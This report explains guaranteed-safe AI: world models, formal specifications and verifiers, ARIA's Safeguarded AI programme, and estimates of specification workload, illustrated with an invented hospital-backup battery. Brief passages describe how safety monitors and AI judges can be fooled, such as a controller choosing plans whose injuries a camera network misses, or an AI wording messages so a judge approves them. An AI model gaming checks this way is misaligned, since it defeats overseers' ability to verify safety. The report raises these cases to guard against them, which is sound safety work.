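# Writing formal safety specifications fast enough for guaranteed-safe AI

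## What a safety specification is and what a proof against it shows

In guaranteed-safe AI, developers ship an AI system with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. David Dalrymple and co-authors set out the approach in a position paper in May 2024. Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that funds this kind of work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its recommended research areas.

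The approach responds to the limits of testing. Developers now judge a model mostly by asking it a finite set of questions, or by having skilled people try to provoke it into unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, objects that such tests can reveal a problem but give little confidence when they reveal none, because users will put the model into situations that no tester tried. The guarantee Dalrymple wants would put an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome across an infinite family of starting conditions.

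### The three parts

Such a guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how the system's actions change them. The safety specification is the full set of formal statements about which behaviours and effects are acceptable. The verifier is the program that checks a proof, or computes a bound, showing that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

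Proving that an AI system won't cause physical harm requires a world model because, as Dalrymple points out, such harm happens in the environment. An instruction to a battery to discharge at 5 MW, for example, can't be judged safe or unsafe without a description of the battery, the wires and whoever is at the other end of them. Some other properties don't require a world model. A developer can show that small changes to an image never change a classifier's answer by looking only at the classifier's inputs and outputs.

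The model can be inexact, but everything it implies must be true of the real system. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) explains this condition, which specialists call sound overapproximation. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50. However, a looser model supports fewer proofs.

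Verifiers also come in grades, and Dalrymple was willing to fund three. The weakest searches for the worst case, and its estimate of the risk becomes correct only in the limit of unlimited computing. The next can also bound its error after a finite amount of computing. The strongest produces a firm upper limit on the risk, in some cases with a certificate, which is a record of the argument that a small, simple program can check. Certificates let people use an AI system they do not trust to search for the proof, even though the search may be long and opaque, because only the checker has to be right.

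A fault in any of the three parts undermines the guarantee. If the verifier has a bug, the proof may be invalid. If the world model is wrong, the proof is valid but doesn't describe the real world. If the specification is wrong, the system can still do what its owners wanted to prevent, even if the proof is valid and the model is accurate. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which shifts attention to the world model and the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the ARIA thesis (May 2026), Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up. By then the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models into tools, including some for writing and auditing specifications.

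### A battery that backs up a hospital

Every later step uses the same invented example, in which a company runs a 40 MWh battery on a regional electricity grid. An AI controller decides, minute by minute, whether the battery charges, discharges or sits idle, and the company earns money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling when it is expensive. The battery is also the emergency supply for a nearby hospital. If the grid fails, the hospital needs 2 MW for 4 hours, or 8 MWh, so a fifth of the battery's capacity has to be in reserve when an outage begins. The two uses conflict because prices tend to peak when the grid is short of power, so selling the last 8 MWh would pay best just when the hospital is most likely to need it.

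The figures in this example, including the temperatures below, are made up, but the kind of system is real. Dalrymple gave real-time power dispatch, "especially complex with energy storage", as a candidate application, and ARIA later funded a project at Oxford on AI agents that coordinate flexible electricity supply and demand at the edge of the grid. According to the Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting the most scalable AI methods for this task. Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, in *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding for power system*, places the project in the part of ARIA's programme that deals with real-world applications.

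### From a requirement to a property

People at the hospital and the company do not talk in formulas. What they want, or want to prevent, is a requirement: "the battery must not overheat". An engineer, or an AI model, turns it into a property, which is one formal statement that a machine can check:

G(cell temperature ≤ 55 °C)

G is short for "globally" and means "always". A proof is an argument that a particular controller has the specified property in a particular world model.

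Turning a requirement into a formal property involves decisions that the requirement left open. Someone has to choose the 55-degree limit and decide whether "cell temperature" means the average over thousands of cells or the hottest one, and whether it means the real temperature or the sensor's reading. A battery can satisfy the formula on the average reading while one cell catches fire, and no proof will expose that, because a proof starts from the formula as written. Here the variable means the real temperature of the hottest cell.

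### Reading the formulas

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, and a few of its symbols are enough for the rest of this report. The notation below follows *The P operator*, a manual page for PRISM, which is a program that checks properties of probabilistic models. Units of time are added to make the notation easier to read.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(A) | A is true at every moment from now on |
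| F(A) | A is true at some moment, now or later ("eventually") |
| F≤6h(A) | A is true at some moment within the next six hours |
| G≤24h(A) | A is true at every moment of the next 24 hours |
| A → B | if A is true, B is true |
| P≥0.999 [ A ] | the probability of A is at least 0.999 |

Engineers build longer properties by putting these inside one another. After an outage the battery may be empty, and the company has to fill the reserve again:

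G(outage ends → F≤6h(stored energy ≥ 8 MWh))

This formula means that whenever an outage ends, the battery holds at least 8 MWh at some moment within the following six hours. The outer G makes the rule apply to every outage. Without it, the formula would apply only to the present moment.

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so in a world model without outages the formula above holds for any controller, including one that never charges the battery. F without a deadline guarantees very little, because a controller that has not yet refilled the reserve can always refill it later. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors, which are programs that watch a running system for violations. It notes that a monitor can catch a breach of G ("always") with no time limit but can never confirm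 that the property holds, since that would require knowing an infinite future. A year of safe temperatures therefore does not prove G(cell temperature ≤ 55 °C), and a proof has to come from reasoning about the model.

Nesting can also weaken a property in ways that are hard to notice in its English wording. One of Kenwright and colleagues' test cases is a car following another that brakes hard. Time runs in ticks of half a second, and a gap of 6 metres or more counts as safe. One property requires that, at every tick from the second to the sixth, the gap is safe at least once in the next four ticks. A car with a safe gap only at ticks 6 and 10 satisfies this property, although it is too close at the other six of the eight ticks the formula covers. In their simulation the follower never came closer than 6 metres, but a proof of the formula alone would not have ruled out a collision.

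Probability bounds need a time limit as well. Suppose the hottest cell has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 55 °C each day, independently of other days. The probability of a year without a breach is then 0.999999^365, or about 0.9996. Over ten years it is about 0.996, and over unlimited time it falls to zero. So this battery satisfies P≥0.999 [ G≤1y(cell temperature ≤ 55 °C) ] but fails the same property over ten years. With no time limit, it fails for any probability bound above zero.

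Some things in a world model have no assigned probability, such as the hour of an outage. PRISM counts a bound on such a model as met only if it holds for every way these open choices could turn out. The hospital's protection would have to hold for the worst-timed outage, which is a much stronger claim than one about an average outage.

The ARIA theses go further and build a comparison into the specification. Dalrymple gives the example of a ceiling on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. For the hospital, this separates a blackout that the controller caused by selling the reserve from one that no battery could have prevented. The specification must also define "doing nothing", which is not obvious for a battery that is half discharged at the start.

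### What a proof of the temperature property shows

A small example shows what a proof is worth. Suppose the world model contains four assumptions: the hottest cell never warms by more than 1 °C a minute; a cell with no current running through it does not warm up if it is hotter than the surrounding air; the air never exceeds 40 °C; and the sensor is never wrong by more than 2 °C. Whatever the AI proposes, the controller follows a cut-off rule: it reads the sensor once a minute and stops all current for the next minute if the reading is above 50 °C.

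Suppose the hottest cell is at 53 °C or below when the sensor takes a reading. If the reading is 50 or less, the true temperature is at most 52, and a minute later it is at most 53. If the reading is above 50, the true temperature is above 48, which is hotter than the air, and the rule has stopped the current, so the cell does not warm. Either way, the temperature stays at or below 53 for the whole minute, and the same argument applies to every later minute. So a battery that starts at 53 °C or below never reaches 55.

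The number 53 works as a certificate. Finding it took some thought, but a checker only has to confirm that the system starts at or below 53, that no single minute takes it above 53, and that 53 is less than 55. The argument requires no analysis of the AI's internals and holds for any neural network, however badly trained, because the cut-off rule overrides the network.

The proof shows that no sequence of events allowed by the model takes the hottest cell past 55 °C, which no amount of testing could show. It does not show that the assumptions are true. A damaged lithium cell, for example, can heat itself with no current running, which violates the second assumption, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof also does not show that 55 °C is the right limit, and it does not cover anything the formula leaves out. A controller that keeps the battery permanently empty satisfies the property,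 and so does one that cuts off the hospital during an outage because the sensor read 51, as the cut-off rule does. Adding further properties can rule out such behavior, but only for harms that someone has thought of.

Engineers can guard against wrong assumptions by monitoring the system while it runs. The monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. If the battery warms by 1.4 °C in a minute, faster than the model allows, the proof no longer applies, even though the temperature may still be a harmless 30 °C. One critic, in the discussion under Ammann's reply, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The criticism is fair if readers take "guarantee" to mean an unconditional one, but it is a weaker objection to the method, because the monitor checks the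 assumptions on which the proof depends.

### How much a specification tries to cover

The same critic dismisses as "risible" the idea that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, or find sound models tight enough to be useful. If engineers were so unsure of the battery's warming rate that they had to allow for 10 °C a minute, the model would still be sound, but it would be too loose for the proof to succeed, because a cell at 52 °C could reach 62 °C within a minute. Engineers can narrow that range by measuring the battery. Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that an AI will not exploit it, and the reply gives no method. Ammann concedes that natural language is too open a domain for formal safety specifications and that chatbots are a poor fit, while electrical grids and supply chains are a good one. The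 battery is therefore a favourable case, and success with it would be little evidence that the approach can handle harms that work through people's beliefs and choices.

Ammann also allows a specification to define only the states that the system must not enter in one particular setting, rather than human preferences as a whole. If a trusted backup controller exists, engineers can verify even less. They need to show only that the AI never takes the system to a state from which the backup could not recover.

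The position paper of May 2024 ranks specifications by ambition from level 0, where there is no safety specification, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything that people might want in every context. AI drafting, in which a model writes the formal text from requirements in ordinary language, belongs at the levels in between where the specification is an explicit text that people can read and correct. A neural network trained on human ratings can also sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, but it contains no formulas to draft or review. Level 7 is out of reach for AI drafting because nobody could supply the complete list of requirements. For the battery, a useful specification would be a few dozen properties about temperature, stored energy, outages and the grid connection, each of which an engineer or a hospital manager could dispute.

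## How much specification work there is and how much time

Specifying one battery takes a few dozen properties, which is a few months' work for a small team, and a country's grids, hospitals and supply chains would need thousands. Nobody knows how soon companies will put AI in control of such systems, but the Safeguarded AI programme finishes at the end of 2027, which gives a deadline to measure the work against.

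### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's programme page puts the budget of Safeguarded AI at £59 million. When the programme began in mid-2024, the plan was for some teams to build mathematical tools, others to train AI models to use them, and others to apply the results to physical systems such as power grids.

ARIA abandoned the model training in November 2025, shortly before applications for its second phase closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, were consistent with this. Specialist teams would therefore have spent public money on abilities that ordinary commercial models were likely to acquire anyway. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not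 that ARIA would select no applicant. The decision moved £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, into tools.

Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason in the May 2026 thesis. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies an AI's output before letting it through. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. The programme instead aims to make society more resilient, above all by using AI to build software that attackers cannot break.

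ARIA changed the applications accordingly, dropping a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, as with the battery, and making cybersecurity the main focus. Projects already under way continue to their scheduled end. Dalrymple's argument for moving towards software was that AI is changing society sooner than expected, so results are needed sooner, and that feedback is much faster in information technology. A later call, open until 1 July 2026, invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to test such components as an attacker would.

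So the shortage of time has already affected which specifications people write. By the end of 2027, the programme will probably have produced good evidence about specifying software and much less about specifying batteries, drug supply chains or clinical trials. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will run another call for applications in 2027. Any team ARIA funded then would have less than a year before the programme ends.

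### What specifications cost before AI

The best-documented effort figures come from seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides what other programs may do. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires. They recorded how long each part of the work took. (A person-month is what one person does in a month.)

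| Work on seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Prototype, with its design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years |
| Setting up the translation of the prototype into a detailed specification | 3 person-months |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 person-years |

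Writing the abstract specification took 3% of the total time spent on it and the seL4-specific proof. The team expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take only 6 person-years, which would raise the specification's share to about 5%. Anyone planning such a project in 2009 would have worried about the proof and treated the specification as a small part of the work.

The 4 person-months cover only writing the specification before the proof tested it. While proving that the detailed specification matched the abstract one, the seL4 team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half corrected faults in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The proof work was also a very thorough review, because people who spend years trying to prove something about a design find out where they have misunderstood it. An AI model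 that does the proving overnight may run into the same difficulties, but the engineers learn from them only if someone arranges for the model to report them. Some of what seL4's developers learned from the proof will now have to come from specification review, which the 4 person-months do not include.

The developers also had the advantage of deciding for themselves what the kernel should do, whereas the battery company has to ask a hospital how long its generators take to start.

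Amazon's experience was quicker. Chris Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reported in 2015 that engineers there learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. TLA+ is a formal language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. The engineers tested their descriptions with a model checker, a program that works through every state of a small version of the design, rather than writing proofs. In the design of one database service, it found a fault that took 35 steps to appear. Finding faults is a more modest aim than guaranteeing their absence, and these engineers were describing systems they already knew well. Two to three weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long a competent engineer needs to become productive, but not of how long it takes to finish a safety specification.

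Specialists disagree about how hard specifications are to write. Anthony Hall, in an essay on the myths of formal methods (the use of mathematics to specify and verify systems), held that any practising engineer should know the mathematics that specifications require. Donaldson (2026), looking back on more than twenty years in the field in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, finds them harder to write than Hall suggested. The two views are compatible if the difficulty lies in deciding what to write. For example, the formula for the battery's temperature limit is one line long, but someone must still decide whether it applies to the average cell or the hottest one, and that decision takes no mathematics.

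### A formula for the workload

Suppose a team has N properties to write. Drafting one takes d hours. Reviewers then go through it in k rounds of r hours each, so a finished property costs d + kr hours, and the whole job costs N(d + kr). If S specialists each work h hours a year, they supply Sh hours a year between them. The time needed, in years, is

T = N(d + kr) / (Sh)

The inputs in this example are invented because nobody has published measured values for safety specifications of physical systems. The example has 2,000 properties to specify, or about fifty systems of the battery's size. Each property takes 10 hours to draft, then goes through two review rounds of 4 hours each, so the total is 36,000 hours. Twenty specialists working 1,500 hours a year each supply 30,000 hours a year, so T is 1.2 years.

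| Case | d | k | r | Hours per property | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People draft | 10 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 1.20 |
| AI drafts 20 times faster | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 0.57 |
| AI drafts, but poorer drafts need twice the rounds | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 16.5 | 1.10 |
| Drafting takes no time at all | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.53 |
| AI drafts and each round takes half as long | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.30 |

Making drafting 20 times faster makes the whole job only 2.1 times faster, because review still takes 8 hours per property. Even instant drafting would make it only 2.25 times faster. Once AI does the drafting, review accounts for 94% of the remaining hours, so halving the length of a review round would save far more time than speeding up drafting any further.

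If AI drafts are poor, extra rounds of review can take up nearly all the time they save. It is now early December 2026, which leaves about thirteen months to meet an end-of-2027 deadline. A team that started now and drafted by hand would finish about seven weeks late. With AI drafts and the usual two rounds of review, it would finish six months early, but with four rounds it would finish a week or two late.

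Whether drafts need four rounds depends on how often they are right. If reviewers catch every fault and send faulty drafts back, and a redraft is as likely to be right as a first draft, then a property needs 1/p rounds on average, where p is the share of drafts that are right. An average of two rounds means that half of drafts are right, and an average of four means that a quarter are. AI drafting would take longer overall than drafting by hand only beyond about 4.4 rounds, when fewer than 23% of drafts are right.

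Published results are better than that. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Of the agent's statements, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. At the 60.5% rate, a property would need 1.65 rounds and the whole job would take 0.47 years. This estimate is probably optimistic. A hospital manager's sentence about emergency power often lacks the settled meaning that a mathematical statement has, which makes it harder to check a draft against. Reviewers also miss faults, and each missed fault shortens the estimate, because the formula counts hours and ignores whether the finished properties are right.

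The formula also leaves out how properties affect one another. After an outage on a hot day, one of the battery's properties requires the controller to refill the hospital's reserve within six hours, but the rule that enforces another may stop all current because the cells are too warm. Someone has to check the properties for such conflicts. Forty properties make 780 pairs, which take a reviewer 13 hours at a minute a pair. A single specification with 2,000 properties has nearly two million pairs, which would take over 33,000 hours and almost double the job. Fifty separate specifications of forty properties each need only about 650 hours. Dividing a large system into parts that can be specified separately therefore saves a great deal of work, provided that the parts really are separate or that a machine can do the comparing.

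Specifications also need upkeep. When seL4's developers added one feature that affected less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year, because the feature broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Donaldson reports growing evidence that AI can make this kind of repair, but people still have to decide whether the changed property is the one they want. If a tenth of the 2,000 properties change each year, the changes will take 1,700 hours a year even if AI drafts them. That is more than a full-time job for one specialist, for as long as the systems run.

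### How many specialists there are

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, said in June 2026 that people alone cannot write the specifications in time. With the inputs above, 20 specialists working without AI would narrowly miss the deadline, and 23 would meet it. Specifying 20,000 properties by the same deadline would take about 225 specialists, or 106 with AI drafting and two rounds of review. Irving's view is therefore much more plausible for a whole country's infrastructure than for a pilot project, and it depends on how many specialists are available.

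*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a proposal addressed to philanthropists, treats the supply of experts as a main constraint. It recommends paying to increase the number of formal-methods experts worldwide and the number of critical systems each can secure, partly through a rapid training fellowship. In the formula, the fellowship raises S, and better tools lower d and r.

AI can help with training too. Donaldson had never used Lean before 2026 and, with an AI model's help, quickly produced a sizeable proof in it. However, Donaldson says deep expertise comes partly from being stuck for a while, and doubts that AI will do much for it. Donaldson expects fewer people with deep knowledge and many more who know enough to be effective. That mix would suit drafting better than review. A reviewer has to notice when a formula is true for the wrong reason, such as an implication that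 holds only because its left side is never true. A newcomer who relies on a model to explain the formula may simply accept the explanation. If S grows by adding such newcomers, k may have to grow too.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus state the common view that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so the conclusion suits their business. But proofs have become easier to produce. Donaldson dates a sharp change to the AI models of late 2025, and Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic used its model Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, the seL4 development came to about 200,000 lines.

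Calling specification the "bottleneck" can mean either that undetected mistakes do the most damage there or that it takes the most time. The case for the first is strong. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however persuasive it looks, so a model's errors in proving waste only time and computing. But no checker can detect that a true theorem is irrelevant. Donaldson concludes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever.

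Whether specification also takes the most time depends on the system. Designing and coding the seL4 kernel took more than two person-years, while its abstract specification took four months, so specification would not have been the slowest step even if the proof had taken no time. AI has since made coding much faster as well, so the comparison may be different today.

Some systems need little specification work. Donaldson's current project, Keystone, which ARIA funds at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. A language model computes its next word, or piece of a word, as a well-defined mathematical function of its stored weights and the preceding text. That function is the specification, and the hard part is proving that heavily optimised code computes it. Such cases may be the exception. Mike Dodds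 of Galois, a formal verification company, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most systems have no specification to verify against. The battery has none, since no mathematical function defines what a hospital should receive during a blackout.

Proof can also remain harder than specification. The number of states an automatic verifier must deal with grows exponentially with the number of components. If the battery has 20 modules and a model sorts each module's temperature into ten bands, there are 10^20 combinations. Donaldson expects AI to help with the tedious work around such tools, such as when a harmless edit makes an earlier proof fail, but sees no way for a language model to shrink the number of states. Donaldson also cites a study of large verification projects suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so,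 a specification twice as long needs a proof four times as long, and if easier proofs lead teams to write more properties, proving them will become laborious again.

The battery's temperature proof avoided this difficulty because a simple cut-off rule overrides the neural network. Keeping a whole grid stable is harder, because there may be no simple action that is always safe. Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. The programme hopes to train a second network to serve as the grid's certificate, as the number 53 did for the battery. Until that succeeds on real grids, the claim that proofs take little effort holds for software but has little support for neural networks that control physical equipment.

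Tolmach and Klaus also include the world model in the bottleneck, and writing properties faster would not improve it. They cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which AI models write formal descriptions of existing software. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. Software descriptions can be compared with existing code, but for the battery, someone has to measure how fast the hottest cell warms at full power, in summer and after years of wear. If those tests take eight months, having an AI model draft the temperature property in half an hour won't let the company prove it any sooner.

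Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* identifies a different remaining obstacle, the difficulty of combining proofs. Verified systems are mostly isolated from one another, because different groups prove things in different languages, for different compilers and hardware, and one group's theorem is seldom in a form that another can use. The battery company would have this problem as soon as it bought parts. Its power electronics supplier may have proved that the equipment stops all current on command, and the company's own proof assumes this. But if the supplier's theorem allows two seconds for the current to stop and the company's proof assumes it stops instantly, the combined system has no guarantee, even though both proofs are valid. An engineer has to find the mismatch and change one of the specifications, and the supplier may have a hundred other customers who rely on its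 existing specification.

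## Choosing which harms to specify first

In the workload formula, the number of properties, N, multiplies everything else, so a team should settle the scope before it chooses tools. Halving N makes the work 2 times faster, while cutting drafting time to zero makes it 2.25 times faster. A team can halve N by ignoring half the harms, but it can also cover the same harms with fewer newly written properties. This table shows five ways to do that for the battery, each with a tradeoff.

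| Way to save work | Example for the battery |
|---|---|
| Reuse one general property across many systems | The control software never crashes |
| State safety for the whole system | In an outage, the hospital gets 2 MW for 4 hours |
| Forbid more than necessary | Never sell the last 8 MWh, whatever the forecast |
| Let a trained network stand for a concept | Run at full power only if a camera network detects nobody inside the fence |
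| Leave the rule in ordinary language for an AI to judge | Messages to the hospital must not mislead its staff |

### One property for many systems

The main example of reuse is Anthropic's verification of 123 open-source libraries with Theorem, a verification start-up. (A library is code that other programs borrow, for instance to read a compressed file.) Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says they did this because AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the usual defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough.

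Anthropic used the same specification for every library. The libraries already belonged to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software, feeding programs huge numbers of random or corrupted inputs and watching for failures. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into a formal property: for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, accepted or rejected them.

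People who had written tests for their own purposes supplied the content of the properties. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes the conversion into formal text as automatic. The same no-crash property applied to 239 entry points, about two per library. The assertions are less reusable because each is a check that a programmer put into the code, such as that a length is never negative, and usually makes sense only in that program.

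Drafting 239 separate properties by hand would take 4,302 hours at the 18 hours per property assumed earlier. A shared property would take 18 hours, plus about 120 hours to confirm that each entry point exercises its library, at half an hour per entry point. Anthropic put the whole project, including proofs, at a few weeks.

The guarantee assumes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with all its code in one file, a fixed memory budget and a modelled version of Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program runs) and misbehaving hardware among the risks that remain. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points, so a function that no fuzz test reaches may still crash. Anthropic also released specifications for targets that it could not prove, so 123 counts only the successes. Some libraries needed patches, and their proofs do not protect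 anyone still running the old version.

Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V. The same source code compiles to different instructions on x86, and those instructions need their own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running under Linux, probably the first such proof published. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but engineers can reuse a finished model for every program compiled for x86.

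Even with a perfect model of the computer, never crashing is a small part of working correctly. For example, a battery controller could sell the hospital's reserve power without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

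Engineers can get a stronger property with little effort if someone has already settled what the software should do. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for the format. OpenNET also describes a new interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal account of Python's behaviour. To check it against real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The two agreed on 99.95% of the programs, and the 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases.

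Theorem's *lf-lean* extends reuse from single properties to whole kinds of task. Its tool rocq-dove takes any Rocq source code and generates the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy, so one generator specifies every future translation. The battery company could similarly require a replacement controller to issue the same commands as the old one. This requires specifying only one property, but it also preserves every fault in the old controller.

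Work on Signal, the encrypted messaging service, gives an idea of the effort needed when reuse is not enough. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs of properties specific to Signal's protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust, three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. Some of those lines describe the processor, and other projects can reuse them.

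Physical systems that share a design offer similar savings. Suppose that of the forty properties for each of fifty batteries, thirty are the same everywhere and ten depend on the site. The company then writes 30 + 50 × 10 = 530 properties instead of 2,000, and the time for twenty specialists drafting by hand falls from 1.2 years to about four months. Reuse saves less time on the world models, because someone still has to measure each battery. It also spreads mistakes, since a badly chosen temperature limit reaches all fifty sites.

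### Safety of the whole system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper behind the approach, applies the guarantee to the AI together with the hardware and software around it. Engineers can therefore specify an outcome, such as "the hospital gets 2 MW for 4 hours", instead of separate properties for the charge meter, the power electronics, the scheduler and the switch that disconnects the hospital from the grid.

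An outcome is also closer to what people care about. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, gives the example of the Perseverance landing on Mars, for which engineers verified that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so eliminating software failures would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Dickson uses the example to argue against guarantees for physical systems, but it is a better argument against treating a guarantee for one part as a guarantee for the whole.

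A property for the whole system can also be easier to meet. Suppose the hospital is allowed to lose power in at most 1 outage in 10,000. If the battery and a diesel generator each fail in 1 outage in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 outage in 10,000, so neither has to meet the standard alone. This calculation doesn't hold if a single flood can disable both supplies, because the failures are then not independent. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a self-driving car with several kinds of sensor.

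Specifying properties for the whole system saves work in drafting and review but makes the proof harder, because the verifier has to handle all the parts at once. Engineers can divide the proof by writing properties for the parts. People don't need to review these as carefully, since the checker confirms that together they imply the property for the whole. Bought-in parts still carry the risk of mismatched assumptions described earlier. Whole-system properties therefore suit systems where only a few outcomes matter and one organisation controls most of the parts.

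### Forbidding more than necessary

The most profitable rule for the battery would let it sell some of the hospital's reserve when an outage is very unlikely. Writing that rule requires a forecast, a probability of outage and an agreed level of risk. A stricter rule avoids all three:

G(no outage and stored energy ≤ 8 MWh → not discharging)

A hospital manager can review this in minutes. In return, the company gives up a fifth of the battery's capacity for trading.

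Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can often find an easier proxy for a complicated notion like harm. For automated medical research, they suggest a limit on how strongly any molecule the AI identifies could cause disease.

The world model can be conservative too, even about people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to list everything people might do and require the proof to hold for all of it. If the hospital's connection cannot carry more than 2 MW, the model can let the staff draw any amount up to that at any time, so it doesn't need a model of human behaviour to predict when they will switch on their equipment.

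A conservative property rules out some useful behaviour but still protects against the harm it addresses. It can cause other harms, though, if stopping is dangerous. The battery's temperature cut-off can disconnect the hospital during an outage. Conservative properties therefore work best when refusing to act is safe. A DNA synthesiser can decline an order, and the battery can sit idle on an ordinary day, but a ventilator has to keep running.

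### Networks that stand for a concept

A definition of "injury" in terms of physical quantities would run to many pages and still miss cases, although people recognise most injuries when they see them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to use a neural network for such a concept inside an otherwise ordinary formula, which is level 4 on their scale of ambition:

P≥0.999 [ G≤1y(the network detects no injury) ]

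Using a neural network to identify injuries saves the work of writing a formal definition, though someone has to collect labelled examples and test the network. Time and probability are still defined exactly, so a verifier can reason about them. But the proof covers only what the network labels as an injury.

The network's measured error rate can understate the risk. Suppose the network misses 2% of injuries in ordinary camera footage. If the controller's choices didn't affect which injuries the network missed, the true rate of injury could exceed the proved limit by only about 2%. But a controller that searches thousands of plans for one that satisfies the formula may choose a plan whose injuries don't show on camera, such as burns under clothing, and the network may miss nearly all of them.

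Learned components are therefore most useful for concrete, visible concepts where the controller has little to gain from fooling the network, such as whether a person is inside the fence. They are poorly suited to judging whether a patient escaped lasting harm, because the evidence may take years to appear.

### Rules in ordinary language

A team can also leave a rule in ordinary language and have an AI judge whether the system complies, which is level 2 on the same scale. This takes no formal drafting time, but no verifier can prove compliance with a sentence whose meaning depends on how a black-box model interprets it, so the evidence has to come from testing. If the judge catches the violation in each of 3,000 test messages, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 violations, provided that later ones resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn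 that self-driving cars' good record may stop being informative once other drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them. The judge's test results would also become unreliable if an AI learned to word its messages so that the judge approved them.

Engineers can rely less on the judge by formalising part of a requirement. Part of "messages to the hospital must not mislead its staff" is easy to formalise: the reserve figure in a message must match the measured energy to within 0.5 MWh. A proof can cover that figure, while the judge checks for other problems, such as a warning buried under reassuring text. This approach suits harms that people can describe but can't define formally, as long as nobody counts the judge's approval as part of the guarantee.

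### The dispute over physical and social harms

Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that useful guarantees are possible for most of the harms that worry AI safety researchers. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the position paper was developed and was offered co-authorship, but does not believe its core claims.

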